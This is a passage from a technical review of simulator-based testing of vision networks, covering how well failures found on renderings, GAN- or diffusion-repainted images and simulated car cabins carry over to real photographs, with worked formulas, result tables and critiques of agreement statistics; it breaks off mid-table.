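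A second set, of 70 animals, does contain every combination of its factors, for a total of 215,040 pictures. If a classifier recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, with everything else equal, the background caused the error. Collected photographs rarely allow that conclusion, because the animal, the light and the camera angle change along with the background.

### From a failed rendering to a failed photograph

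To find real counterparts of their failures, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, and posed their meshes to match. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier also failed on 98.3% of the renderings, only slightly above its failure rate of about 97% on random renderings. The comparison also starts from failed photographs, whereas a tester starts with a failed rendering and wants to know whether the photograph would fail too.

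Two smaller checks are more convincing. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and its matching rendering the same label in 40 of 56 cases where the photographs were not selected for failure. Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and the classifier mislabelled some frames. Unusual views therefore do cause errors in real images, but the classifier's label for a rendering matches its label for the photograph only some of the time.

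Leclerc and colleagues checked whether ResNet-18's results on renderings held for real photographs, which is what testers need to know. They furnished a studio, built a careful 3D copy of it, and used the copy to render objects that they also had in physical form. For each object, they picked five renderings that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated each scene in the studio, using a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the camera view, and photographed it.

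In 85% of the pairs, the classifier either succeeded on both images or failed on both. It had failed on half the chosen renderings, so agreement would have been 50% if the simulator had no connection to reality. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, perhaps because scanning captures shiny surfaces poorly and records reflections as part of the object's colour. It was higher for the bowl and the mug, so the classifier's low accuracy on them against a white background may be due more to unusual specimens than to poor rendering.

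With 85% agreement, a simulated failure is a good reason to set up the scene and photograph it, but the agreement is too low for estimating how often a classifier fails on photographs. Suppose that the 15% disagreement applies equally to passes and failures, and that a classifier fails on 5% of renderings. It would then fail on 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.5% of the matching photographs, and about three quarters of those failures would be in scenes that it had passed in simulation. The check also covers only one room, whose lighting Leclerc and colleagues had reproduced with great care. They did not compare renderings with photographs in the settings shown in the 408 panoramas.

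### The same streets, filmed and simulated

Restaging pictures one by one is slow. In 2024, the Dutch research organisation TNO instead compared whole sets of real and simulated images, using pictures of ordinary traffic although it had military uses in mind. Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues tested two detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the larger YOLOv8l, in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*. A detector has to locate each vehicle as well as label it, so its score, average precision (from 0 to 1), reflects both.

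The first comparison used five drives around Karlsruhe from the KITTI collection, which other researchers had copied scene by scene in Unity. The easiest and hardest drives were the same in simulation as in reality. For the larger detector, a forest road scored 0.86 in reality and 0.88 in simulation, and a road with a busy intersection scored 0.50 in both. A crowded urban area scored 0.75 in reality and 0.63 in simulation. Part of that gap comes from the labels. People had marked 2,898 vehicles in the real pictures of the urban drive, while the software marked 5,327 in the copies, including cars almost completely hidden behind others. A classifier test can have the same problem if a lamp post hides most of the object but the label stays.

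Fokkinga and colleagues also modelled an intersection in Eindhoven themselves, using aerial images and public building models, and placed vehicles at random along the lanes.

| Detector and pictures | Dry day | Rainy day | Dry night | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, real | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| YOLOv8n, simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| YOLOv8l, real | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
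| YOLOv8l, simulated | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

On a rainy night, the larger detector scored almost the same on simulated pictures as on real ones, but its score fell for different reasons. Darkness alone lowered its score on real pictures by 0.03 and rain at night lowered it by a further 0.15, while in the simulation darkness lowered it by 0.17 and rain had no further effect. Fokkinga and colleagues suggest using simulation to identify difficult conditions and then collecting real pictures of them. Here that would have meant also collecting pictures on dry nights, when the detector had little trouble with real pictures. The real scores are uncertain, since each comes from 60 labelled frames of a single video.

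Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to check a simulator without labelled photographs. They compared where in the picture the detector placed its boxes and how its confidence changed with distance. The distribution of box positions differed significantly between real and simulated pictures in every scene, even on the road where the larger detector scored 0.50 in both, so the comparison could not identify the scenes where the simulated score was accurate. They conclude that validating a simulator still requires real data.

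## Driver and cabin monitoring: fitting a simulator to real failures

When a network fails on a simulated image, the tester can look up the simulator settings that produced the image. A photograph has no such settings, so an engineer who wants to know why a driver-monitoring network fails on real people has to look through the photographs and guess. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) proposes SEDE, a method that searches for simulator settings that produce images similar to the photographs on which the network failed, then identifies what those settings have in common.

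SEDE is meant for companies that build networks the way IEE does. IEE's engineers train a network on simulated images, fine-tune it (continue the training) with some photographs added, and test it on other photographs.

### From failed photographs to simulator settings

1. SEDE groups the misclassified photographs with HUDD, the heatmap clustering that IEE's gaze classifier went through.
2. For each cluster, an evolutionary search looks for 25 varied simulator images that belong to it.
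3. For each of these images, another search looks for a similar one in the cluster that the network gets wrong. A further search then looks for a close neighbour of each failing image that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the settings of the failing and passing images and writes rules that separate them.
5. The simulator produces new images that match the rules, and the engineers retrain the network with them.

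Step 2 needs a test of whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster of photographs. SEDE bases this on how the network processes the image, not on what the image looks like to a person. It takes the most central photograph in the cluster, called the medoid, and measures the distance from its heatmap to the heatmap of the farthest photograph. This distance is the cluster's radius. For a simulated image i, it computes

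d(i) = (heatmap distance from i to the medoid) / radius

and counts the image as a member if d(i) is at most 1. With a radius of 0.10, an image at distance 0.25 has a d of 2.5 and is outside the cluster, while one at distance 0.08 has a d of 0.8 and is inside.

The search minimises

F(i) = s(i) if d(i) ≤ 1, and d(i) otherwise.

Here s(i) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the settings of i are to those of its nearest neighbour among the other candidates. An image outside the cluster always scores worse than one inside, so the search first moves its candidates into the cluster and then spreads them out. Without this spread, the search might return 25 images of blue-eyed people with their heads turned, and the rule learner could not determine which of the two features mattered.

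The passing neighbours in step 3 have a similar purpose. If an image fails at 52 degrees of head turn, a nearly identical one that passes at 49 shows where the failures start much more precisely than a passing image of someone looking straight ahead.

### One learned rule

The rule learner, an existing program called PART, returns a list that applies from the top down, with the first matching line giving the prediction. Fahmy and colleagues print one such list for a network that classifies head poses. In plain words, it reads:

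1. Head turned more than 50.34 degrees: failure.
2. Head turned less than 13.34 degrees: correct.
3. Head tilted more than 60 degrees and turned more than 30: failure.
4. Head tilted 60 degrees or less: correct.
5. Anything else: failure.

A head turned 55 degrees matches the first line, so the prediction is that the network will fail. A head turned 40 degrees and tilted 10 reaches the fourth line, so the prediction is that the network will answer correctly. A head turned 20 degrees and tilted 65 matches none of the first four lines, so the prediction is failure. The list reduces to one condition: the network is likely to fail if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned at least 13.34 degrees and tilted more than 60.

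PART leaves out any setting whose range is the same in the failing and passing images. If everyone in the cluster is looking up, the people in the neighbouring passing images probably are too, so the list would omit this condition. SEDE therefore adds each missing setting's range in the failing images. In the paper's example, this adds the condition that the vertical head angle is above 10 degrees.

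A plausible explanation for the rule is that a head turned that far hides most of one eye from the camera. Attaoui and colleagues found a similar cluster when they applied SAFE to a head-pose network, and thought the hidden eye was causing the errors. The threshold's two decimal places mean little, because SEDE learns each list from at most 25 failing and 25 passing images, and a few different images near the boundary would move the threshold. "About 50 degrees" is a safer reading.

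Even an approximate threshold is more useful than a folder of similar photographs, because an engineer can use it to estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far. This estimate helps with the analysis of triggering conditions under the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448.

### Two simulators and three networks

The experiments used two simulators that IEE built on existing character-modelling software. Both render with Blender. IEE-Faces takes 20 seconds per image and has 13 parameters: three each for the camera's direction, the camera's location, the lamp's location and the head pose, and one that selects a ready-made face. IEE-Humans takes 100 seconds per image and has 23 parameters. It adds age, gender, lamp colour, the size of the iris and pupil, and skin details such as freckles and veins, but its only camera setting is height.

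Two of the networks classify head pose into nine classes, such as "turned left" and "looking up". One was trained on images from IEE-Faces and the other on images from IEE-Humans. The third network locates 27 landmarks on a face, such as points along the eyebrows, and is not a classifier. Its prediction for an image counts as correct if the average error is below four pixels. It was trained on images from IEE-Faces because IEE-Humans does not record where the landmarks are.

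The table gives each network's accuracy after fine-tuning, in percent.

| Network | Simulator | Simulated test images | Real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose | IEE-Faces | 87.10 | 51.65 |
| Head pose | IEE-Humans | 85.23 | 51.03 |
| Face landmarks | IEE-Faces | 43.22 | 80.06 |

A tester who had only simulated images would have overestimated the performance of both head-pose networks by about 35 percentage points and underestimated that of the landmark network by about 37. The training data probably explains part of these errors. The landmark network's fine-tuning set contained 6,000 photographs and 3,000 simulated images, whereas photographs made up less than 3 per cent of the head-pose sets.

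The two head-pose networks did almost equally well on photographs, but the test was too narrow to show that the extra detail in IEE-Humans is worthless. The photographs came from BIWI, a collection with 20 people, only two of whom sat close enough to the camera to resemble a driver filmed from a dashboard. Fahmy and colleagues used one person's photographs for training and the other's for testing. All 500 test photographs therefore show the same face, and the networks' scores differ by 0.62 points, or about three photographs. The order of the two networks could easily change with another person.

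The IEE-Faces network was also fine-tuned on more simulated images than the IEE-Humans network (21,500 against 18,000), but the IEE-Humans network trained for longer. A fair comparison would render the same poses in both simulators, train on equal numbers of images and test on photographs of many drivers.

### Failures that the simulators could not reproduce

HUDD sorted the failed photographs into 31 clusters, and SEDE found simulated images for 27 of them. SEDE covered all 11 clusters for the IEE-Humans network but only 7 of 10 for the head-pose network trained with IEE-Faces. Fahmy and colleagues attribute this to the limited control IEE-Faces offers. A search in the style of DeepJanus covered 26 clusters and plain NSGA-II covered 23, so most of the uncovered clusters were hard for every method.

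For one more cluster, SEDE found members, but the network got none of them wrong. The network may have failed on the photographs because of jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. Fahmy and colleagues found a similar case in the earlier HUDD experiments, where two clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, a feature missing from the training images. Neither of IEE's simulators has a setting for teeth. SEDE can explain a failure only in terms of the simulator's parameters, but an empty cluster is at least a sign that a parameter may be missing.

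The searches are also slow, taking about 80 hours per cluster with IEE-Faces and 400 hours with IEE-Humans at the paper's settings. Processing the 11 IEE-Humans clusters one after another would take about six months, although they can be processed in parallel and shorter searches might be enough. The first search had reached all 11 clusters after 20 of its 200 hours.

### Accuracy inside the rules

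To check the rules for the remaining 26 clusters, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images that matched each one and measured the network's accuracy on them. The table shows the percentage accuracy on these images and on randomly generated ones.

| Network | Random images | Lowest for any rule | Average over rules | Highest for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.0 | 6.2 | 50.0 | 79.8 |
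| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2 | 34.0 | 49.2 | 66.6 |
| Face landmarks | 43.2 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 39.2 |

The drop was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules. The rules clearly identify settings at which the networks do worse, but for head pose the networks still classified about half of the matching images correctly. A line that ends in "failure" therefore describes settings at which the network is more likely, but not certain, to fail.

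This check used only simulated images, so it does not show that the rules describe the photographs SEDE started from. A simulated head and a photograph can produce similar heatmaps for different reasons. For head pose, one could test the rules directly against the photographs, because BIWI records the head angles in each one. If the rule for a cluster begins at 50.34 degrees, the people in its photographs should have their heads turned about that far. None of the paper's experiments makes this comparison.

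### What the new images repaired

SEDE generated 50 images from each cluster's rules for retraining. Fahmy and colleagues mixed them with all the photographs from the earlier fine-tuning and 5 per cent of the original simulated images. They compared the result with retraining on the same number of random simulated images and on images chosen by HUDD. The table gives percentage accuracy on the real test photographs.

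| Network | Before | Random | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face landmarks | 80.06 | 77.41 | 79.94 | 86.14 |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 51.65 | 44.33 | 45.80 | 56.15 |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 51.03 | 55.57 | 60.65 | 69.68 |

SEDE improved all three networks and beat both alternatives each time. But as in the retraining experiments with eye images, the comparison with random selection favours SEDE because its new images resemble failures in the test photographs. Each figure is also an average over several runs. In each run, the team retrained a network three times and kept the version that did best on those photographs, which raises the scores of all three methods compared with the original network. For head pose, the gains may partly reflect a better fit to one person's face.

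The biggest gain, 18.65 points, came with IEE-Humans, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute the smaller gains with IEE-Faces to its less realistic images. But random images from IEE-Humans also helped, while random images from IEE-Faces made results worse, so SEDE's lead over random selection was similar for the two head-pose networks, at 14.1 and 11.8 points. IEE-Humans may produce better training images however they are selected. That is some evidence that detail helps, though the differences in training data and the single test face weaken it too.

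### Asking a vision-language model about the cabin

Carmakers are also trying out vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and reply in words. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tests three general models and two BMW prototypes with a tool called ISU-Test. In the main experiment, the models answered questions such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt by choosing from a fixed list of answers, so for each question they acted like an image classifier.

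The input model describes one car's interior. Its parameters include the driver's height, weight and expression, the seat belt, the position of a phone, the child seat and the direction it faces, the luggage and the light outside. The driver's body comes from SMPL-X, a model of human shape learned from thousands of 3D scans, and the software wraps the belt around each body. Constraints rule out impossible scenes, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.

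A scene's score is the weighted share of correct answers to 12 questions. Eight of them, including those about the belt and the child, count for 0.10 each, and the other four, including the one about the driver's expression, count for 0.05 each. If the model mistakes a happy driver for a serious one and misses the belt, the scene scores 0.85. An evolutionary search looks for low-scoring scenes that differ from those already found.

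The table shows the percentage of generated scenes that counted as failures. One wrong answer is enough in the "any error" columns, while the score has to fall to roughly 0.8 in the "serious" columns.

| System | Any error, search | Any error, random | Serious, search | Serious, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2 | 71.7 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0 | 38.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
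| MoonDream2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW ISU | 66.5 | 37.2 | 20.8 | 5.7 |
| BMW ISU-Flash | 61.7 | 30.0 | 14.2 | 2.3 |

The search helps most in finding serious failures, which random scenes seldom trigger except in MoonDream2, a small model that fails on everything. All five systems date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models.

The simulator may have caused some of the errors. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one, and the simulator created the smile by adjusting a few numbers that deform the SMPL-X face. If people could not recognize that smile either, the images would be invalid for the question about the driver's expression. Gemini-2.5-Flash and the BMW systems most often got the direction of the baby seat wrong.

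Sorokin and Friedl also had the three general models describe scenes freely, and compared each description with a reference sentence filled in from the settings. This method is much less reliable. One description got a low score of 0.56, which they attribute to it leaving out the driver's gender and the state of the seat belt, but the description does mention that the driver is buckled in.

### Rendered scenes rebuilt in a real car

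To test whether the results hold outside the simulator, the team rebuilt 53 rendered scenes in a real vehicle, chosen at random from the passing and failing tests of ISU-Flash. Three people with suitable builds played the driver, a doll represented the baby, and the phone, can and child seat were real. The work took up to six hours, which is fast compared with collecting such scenes on the road. Three assessors who had not helped to develop the tool compared each photograph with its rendering and judged, by majority vote, that all 53 pairs showed the same scene.

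ISU-Flash then answered the questions for both images in each pair. Its answers can vary from run to run, so the team ran it three times per image and took the majority answer to each question. They calculated

agreement = (both correct + both wrong) / all answers compared

and got 89%. If all 12 questions counted for every pair, there were 636 comparisons, and the two images led to different results in about 70 of them. Disagreement was only 2% for questions about the driver, such as expression and gender. ISU-Flash had more trouble with luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and with a black belt across a black shirt.

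### Agreement when most answers are correct

The formula gives the same weight to a correct answer on both images as to an error on both, but only an error on both shows that a simulated failure recurs in reality. The two invented cases below have the same agreement. The first four rows are percentages of all answers.

| | Errors are rare | Errors are common |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on both images | 88 | 60 |
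| Wrong on both images | 1 | 29 |
| Wrong only on the simulated image | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong only on the real image | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement | 89% | 89% |
| Simulated errors that recur on the real image | 1 in 6 | 29 in 34 |

ISU-Flash is probably closer to the first case. It made at least one error in 30% of random scenes and 62% of scenes from the search. If errors were independent and equally likely for all 12 questions, about 3% and 8% of its answers would be wrong. The paper's text reports only the combined rate, so the share of simulated errors that recurred is unknown. Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely transfer to real settings. That may be true, but it does not follow from 89% agreement.

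Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. In the first invented case, the answers are correct on 94% of the simulated images and 93% of the real ones, so pₑ = 0.94 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.878 and κ is about 0.10. In the second case, κ is 0.76. The 85% agreement that Leclerc and colleagues found in their furnished studio is likewise stronger evidence than this 89%, because pₑ in the studio was 50%.

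Real data can show the same pattern. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but the agreement expected by chance was 86%, so κ was only 0.18. Their agreement on the rare "unfit" verdict was only 22%.

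Kappa also has weaknesses. It depends on how common each answer is, as Kowalska and colleagues stress. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that when kappa is used to compare two classifiers' errors, it cannot be high if their accuracies differ greatly and is undefined if neither makes any errors. The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts so that readers can calculate whatever they need.

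The 89% also refers to individual answers, whereas ISU-Test counts a scene as a failure if any answer in it is wrong. The 70 disagreements over 53 scenes average more than one per scene, and if they were spread at random, only about a quarter of the pairs would match on all 12 questions. Some of the disagreement is not due to the simulator, however, because ISU-Flash gave consistent answers in only a little over 90% of cases when given the same image again.

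Safaei and colleagues' warning that matching outputs can have different causes applies here too. *C-DFF* (2026) proposes comparing the kinds of object a driving network relies on in a real image and in its synthetic twin. However, the two images have to match closely in viewpoint, and scenes restaged by hand with different people may not match well enough.

Sorokin and Friedl also tried to make the renderings look more like photographs by using neural style transfer, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another. They took the style from a single rebuilt scene. Agreement rose by 2.6%, perhaps because objects that are hard to see in the real car became hard to see in the renderings too. Newer image generators produced more realistic pictures in preliminary trials, but they sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, so the pictures no longer matched the simulator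 settings used to label them.

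## City streets and the surface of Mars: making simulated scenes look real

When an image generator repaints a simulated scene, the new picture can stop matching the settings that label it, as happened with the driver's arms in the car cabin. Generating the picture from the label itself can reduce this risk. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) do this in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* with a method called DESIGNATE, which they tried on scenes of city streets and the surface of Mars.

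The tested networks perform semantic segmentation, which means they assign every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. They classify pixels rather than whole images, so they are not image classifiers in the strict sense. The correct answer for an image is a complete map of pixel labels, which a simulator can produce with every rendering.

### A picture painted from its own label

To simulate streets, Attaoui and colleagues used AirSim, Microsoft's open-source simulator for cars and drones. Its landscapes resemble American residential areas, but the network under test was trained on Cityscapes, photographs from 50 European cities, mostly in Germany. For Mars, they built their own simulator, MarsSim, with the Unreal game engine and AirSim's plugins. The Mars network came from a project with the European Space Agency and was trained on AI4MARS, a set of labelled photographs from NASA's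 rovers.

1. The search picks a position and a direction for the vehicle.
2. The simulator renders the view and its segmentation map.
3. Pix2PixHD, a GAN that learns from matched pairs of images, turns the map into a realistic picture. It had trained on the same photographs as the network under test, each paired with its map.
4. The network segments the realistic picture, and the software compares the result with the simulator's map.

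The GAN receives only the location of each class of object. It determines details such as the colour of a car or the brightness of the sky, and the tester cannot set them. It changes how surfaces look but keeps the street layout of the simulated American suburb. Because the GAN was trained on the network's own training photographs, it is unlikely to generate conditions that are missing from them.

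### Two scores for each scene

DESIGNATE uses NSGA-II with an archive, much as DeepJanus does, and minimises two scores. For streets, the accuracy score measures how well the network finds cars:

F_accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The score for cars is the intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of car pixels the network marks correctly, FP is the number of other pixels it marks as car, and FN is the number of car pixels it misses. If a scene has 10,000 car pixels and the network marks 9,000 pixels as car, 7,500 of them correctly, the score is 7,500 / (7,500 + 1,500 + 2,500) ≈ 0.65. For Mars, the score is the average IoU over all classes, such as sand, soil and bedrock.

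An irrelevant scene gets a score of 2, which is worse than any relevant scene can get, so the search drops it. A street scene is irrelevant if it has no cars, if cars fill more than 40% of the picture, or if the vehicle is off the road. A Mars scene is irrelevant if the sky fills more than 70% of the picture.

The other score rewards variety:

F_similarity = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the distance to the most similar picture in the archive, measured on features from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. Attaoui and colleagues chose features over pixels because a slight turn of the car shifts every pixel without creating a new situation. A distance of 24 gives a score of 0.04. If d is below a threshold (18 in the street experiments), the score is again 2.

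### What the search found with and without the GAN

Each search generated 1,200 scenes, and the team ran every method ten times. The table shows the network's IoU on the resulting images, so lower values mean worse mistakes. TACTIC is an older method that uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs.

| Method | Test images from | Streets, median | Streets, lower quartile | Mars, median |
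|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | GAN | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE, accuracy score only | GAN | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | simulator | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random settings | GAN | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepJanus | simulator | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | GAN | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| TACTIC | GAN, from photographs | 0.82 | 0.75 | not run |

The network found no car pixels in at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street images. DESIGNATE's street images were also the most varied, with a median feature distance of 14.97, compared with 12.90 without the GAN and 10.99 for random settings.

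On Mars, the search without the GAN produced the lowest scores by far. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to MarsSim's crude images, which cause the network to make errors that it would not make on real photographs. That is plausible, but it means that they treat a low score as a success on streets and as a sign of bad images on Mars. We can't tell from the score alone whether the network failed because the scene was hard or because the image was unrealistic.

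### Whether the painted car is there

If the map has a car where the GAN painted only road, a network that correctly recognises the road gets a low score. The reverse error, a painted car where the map has road, has the same effect. TACTIC shows how large the problem can be. In its rain and daytime snow pictures, the network's median IoU was only 0.10, and Attaoui and colleagues could see no cars in them. (The overall figures for TACTIC must leave most of these pictures out, because its 5th percentile is 0.69.)

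They write that only people can tell whether a picture matches its map, but they replace people with a rule of thumb. For 1,000 random street scenes, they had the network segment both the simulator's rendering and the GAN's picture, and calculated

Δ = IoU on the rendering − IoU on the GAN's picture.

A network trained on photographs should do better on the realistic picture, so a large positive Δ suggests that the GAN has left a car out of the picture. The search rejects any scene with Δ above 0.1. The team did not use this rule for the Mars scenes, where they had seen no GAN pictures that looked less realistic than MarsSim's.

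The rule uses the output of the network under test to decide which test images to keep. It therefore discards images that reveal real faults, such as when the network detects a car in a plain rendering but misses it against a realistic background. It also keeps a realistic image that has lost a car from the rendering if the network missed that car in the rendering too.

The published scores also suggest that either the rule let through some images it should have rejected or the search without the GAN worked badly. An image with an IoU of 0 can pass the rule only if the network scored at most 0.1 on the simulator's rendering of the same scene. DESIGNATE kept about 180 images with an IoU of 0 per run (a quarter of 721). Yet the search without the GAN, which looked for low-scoring renderings directly, found only about 60 with an IoU below 0.21.

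There is also direct evidence that the GAN removes cars. DeepJanus often placed cars so far away that they covered only a few pixels, and the GAN made them disappear because its training photographs contained no cars that small. The map still contains these cars, so the label is wrong. Attaoui and colleagues nevertheless consider the disappearance an advantage, since distant cars hardly matter for driving.

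### Retraining as a check on the labels

Attaoui and colleagues cite the effect of adding up to 900 of the pictures to the training data as evidence that the pictures are mostly right. Wrong labels should make a network worse on real photographs, or at least not improve it. The table gives the median IoU on real photographs that were not used for training.

| Images added to the training data | Streets | Mars |
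|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, but longer training | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Random settings with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DeepJanus | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| TACTIC | 0.84 | not run |

DESIGNATE's images helped most in both settings. On streets, they raised the 5th percentile from 0.00 to 0.34, while every other method left it at zero. These gains are good evidence that many of the images match their maps, but training can still work with a share of wrong labels that would badly distort a count of failures.

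The GAN helped when combined with DESIGNATE's search, more clearly on Mars, where the simulator was cruder. When it was added to DeepJanus, the city street images became slightly less useful for retraining, and the Mars images were no more or less useful. The DeepJanus results therefore don't support Attaoui and colleagues' conclusion that testers should always add a GAN to a simulator-based search.

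### Searching without a correct answer

Many simulators cannot supply a segmentation map, including PANGU, which space companies use to render planets and asteroids. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) therefore presents ORBIT, a method that replaces the accuracy score with four scores that can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

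The most successful one compares the network's answers for an image I and its mirror image:

F_flip = mIoU(flip(P(I)), P(flip(I)))

P is the network's prediction, and mIoU is the average IoU over the classes. If the network marks a big rock on the left of the original, it should mark the same rock on the right of the mirror image. If it doesn't, at least one of the predictions is wrong. The same idea works for a classifier, which should still label a mirrored van as a van, but should change the label of a mirrored eye from looking to the top left to looking to the top right. However, the score doesn't reflect errors the network makes in both images, such as overlooking the rock each time.

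The other scores measure how much predictions change when noise is added to the image, how much inner activations differ from those seen in training (surprise adequacy), and how much predictions vary when random neurons are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). In the Mars experiments, the median mIoU of the images each search found was 0.44 for flipping, 0.48 for noise, 0.50 for surprise adequacy and 0.63 for dropout. DESIGNATE's search, which used the correct answers, reached 0.50, and random settings gave 0.64. Dropout did worst of the four scores, probably because an uncertain network can still be right.

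Retraining with images from the flipping search raised the median on real photographs from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.53 for DESIGNATE and 0.49 for random images. The advantage over random images was larger among the worst predictions, with a 5th percentile of 0.20 for the flipping search and 0.11 for random images.

Those experiments still used Pix2PixHD, which needs the map to generate an image. Attaoui and Pastore then switched to CycleGAN, which needs neither maps nor matched pairs. It trains one generator to turn renderings into photographs and another to turn them back, and penalises any difference between the original rendering and the reconstructed one. The median after retraining was 0.51, so the change did no harm. An engineer without maps would still have to label all the new images by hand before retraining on them, but the search would already have picked images on which the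 network is likely to fail.

### Which measures of image quality predict a network's errors

A tester could check a generator's pictures with a standard measure of image quality instead of with the network under test. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, examined 13 of these measures on two tasks. The tasks were detecting vehicles with YOLOv3, using the KITTI drives and their Unity copies, and steering a small model car with DAVE-2 around an indoor track that also existed in simulation. Neither network is a classifier, but testers of classifiers also need to know whether the network treats a generated picture like a real one.

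They translated simulated pictures into realistic ones with CycleGAN and pix2pix, the forerunner of Pix2PixHD, using versions of each from early, middle and late in training. For each of these six generators, they measured how closely the quality scores tracked the difference between the network's error on translated pictures and on real ones.

The table shows the lowest and highest correlation across the six generators. All the measures rise as two images become less alike, so a useful measure should have a clearly positive correlation.

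| What the measure compares | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (mean squared error) | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| Features from a general image classifier | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Segmentation by a general-purpose network | −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.10 to 0.25 |
| Segmentation by a network tuned to the task, all classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| The same, but only vehicles or only road | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

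For vehicle detection with pix2pix, pictures closer to the photograph pixel by pixel tended to cause larger errors. Only the last measure, OC-TSS, worked in every case. It segments the picture before and after translation and compares one class, which is vehicles for the detector and road for the steering network. It needs no matching photograph, so it is practical where real images are scarce.

Even OC-TSS predicts a network's error only roughly. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the error, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. OC-TSS also failed to track which parts of the image the networks relied on. The Fréchet inception distance, a popular measure that compares whole collections of images, had a correlation of 0.64 with the steering error but only 0.24 with the detection error, and those figures come from just six sets of translated images.

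### Diffusion models inside a driving simulator

DESIGNATE tests a network on one picture at a time. Testing a network while it drives requires a new picture at every moment, each consistent with the last. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, added a generator of such pictures to the Udacity simulator, which is based on Unity. The simulator still computes how the car moves. The generator repaints the camera picture, the network under test steers by the repainted picture, and its command goes back to the simulator.

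They compared three ways of repainting:

- Instruction editing gives a diffusion model the whole picture and a request such as "change season to autumn". Nothing prevents it from altering the road.
- Inpainting uses the simulator's map to keep the road pixels as they are and repaints everything else.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole picture lightly, guided by the edges in the original, so that the road and the new background fit together.

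A validator based on OC-TSS compares the road before and after editing, and rejects the picture if the score is below 0.9, where 1 means the roads are identical. It rejected about 48% of the pictures from instruction editing, less than 1% of those from inpainting and 12% of those from inpainting with refinement.

To check the validator, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of pictures, half of which it had accepted, and asked whether the two roads were the same. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs. The validator had accepted 51 of these, 3 of them wrongly, and rejected 36, 16 of them wrongly. The paper's figure of 3% for invalid pictures that were accepted is a share of all 87 pairs, but of the 23 pairs that people judged different, the validator accepted 3, or 13%. In a separate survey, people rated pictures from inpainting with refinement as the most realistic and those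 from instruction editing as the least.

Diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per picture, which was too slow for long drives, so the team trained a CycleGAN for each condition to imitate the diffusion model's results. Each CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per picture and lengthened a drive by only 2%. However, survey participants judged the diffusion models' pictures, not the CycleGAN pictures used in the drives. The validator also checks the CycleGAN pictures, so large changes to the road should still be rare.

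### Six hundred failures and their sources

Baresi and colleagues tested four steering networks under nine conditions, from sunny weather to a dust storm, with each way of repainting. These 108 drives produced 600 failures, meaning that the car left its lane or hit something. The simulator's own weather and times of day had produced 31. Adding up the published counts by method gives a less impressive picture:

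| Repainting method | Drives | Failures | Failures per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 36 | 411 | 11.4 |
| Inpainting | 36 | 97 | 2.7 |
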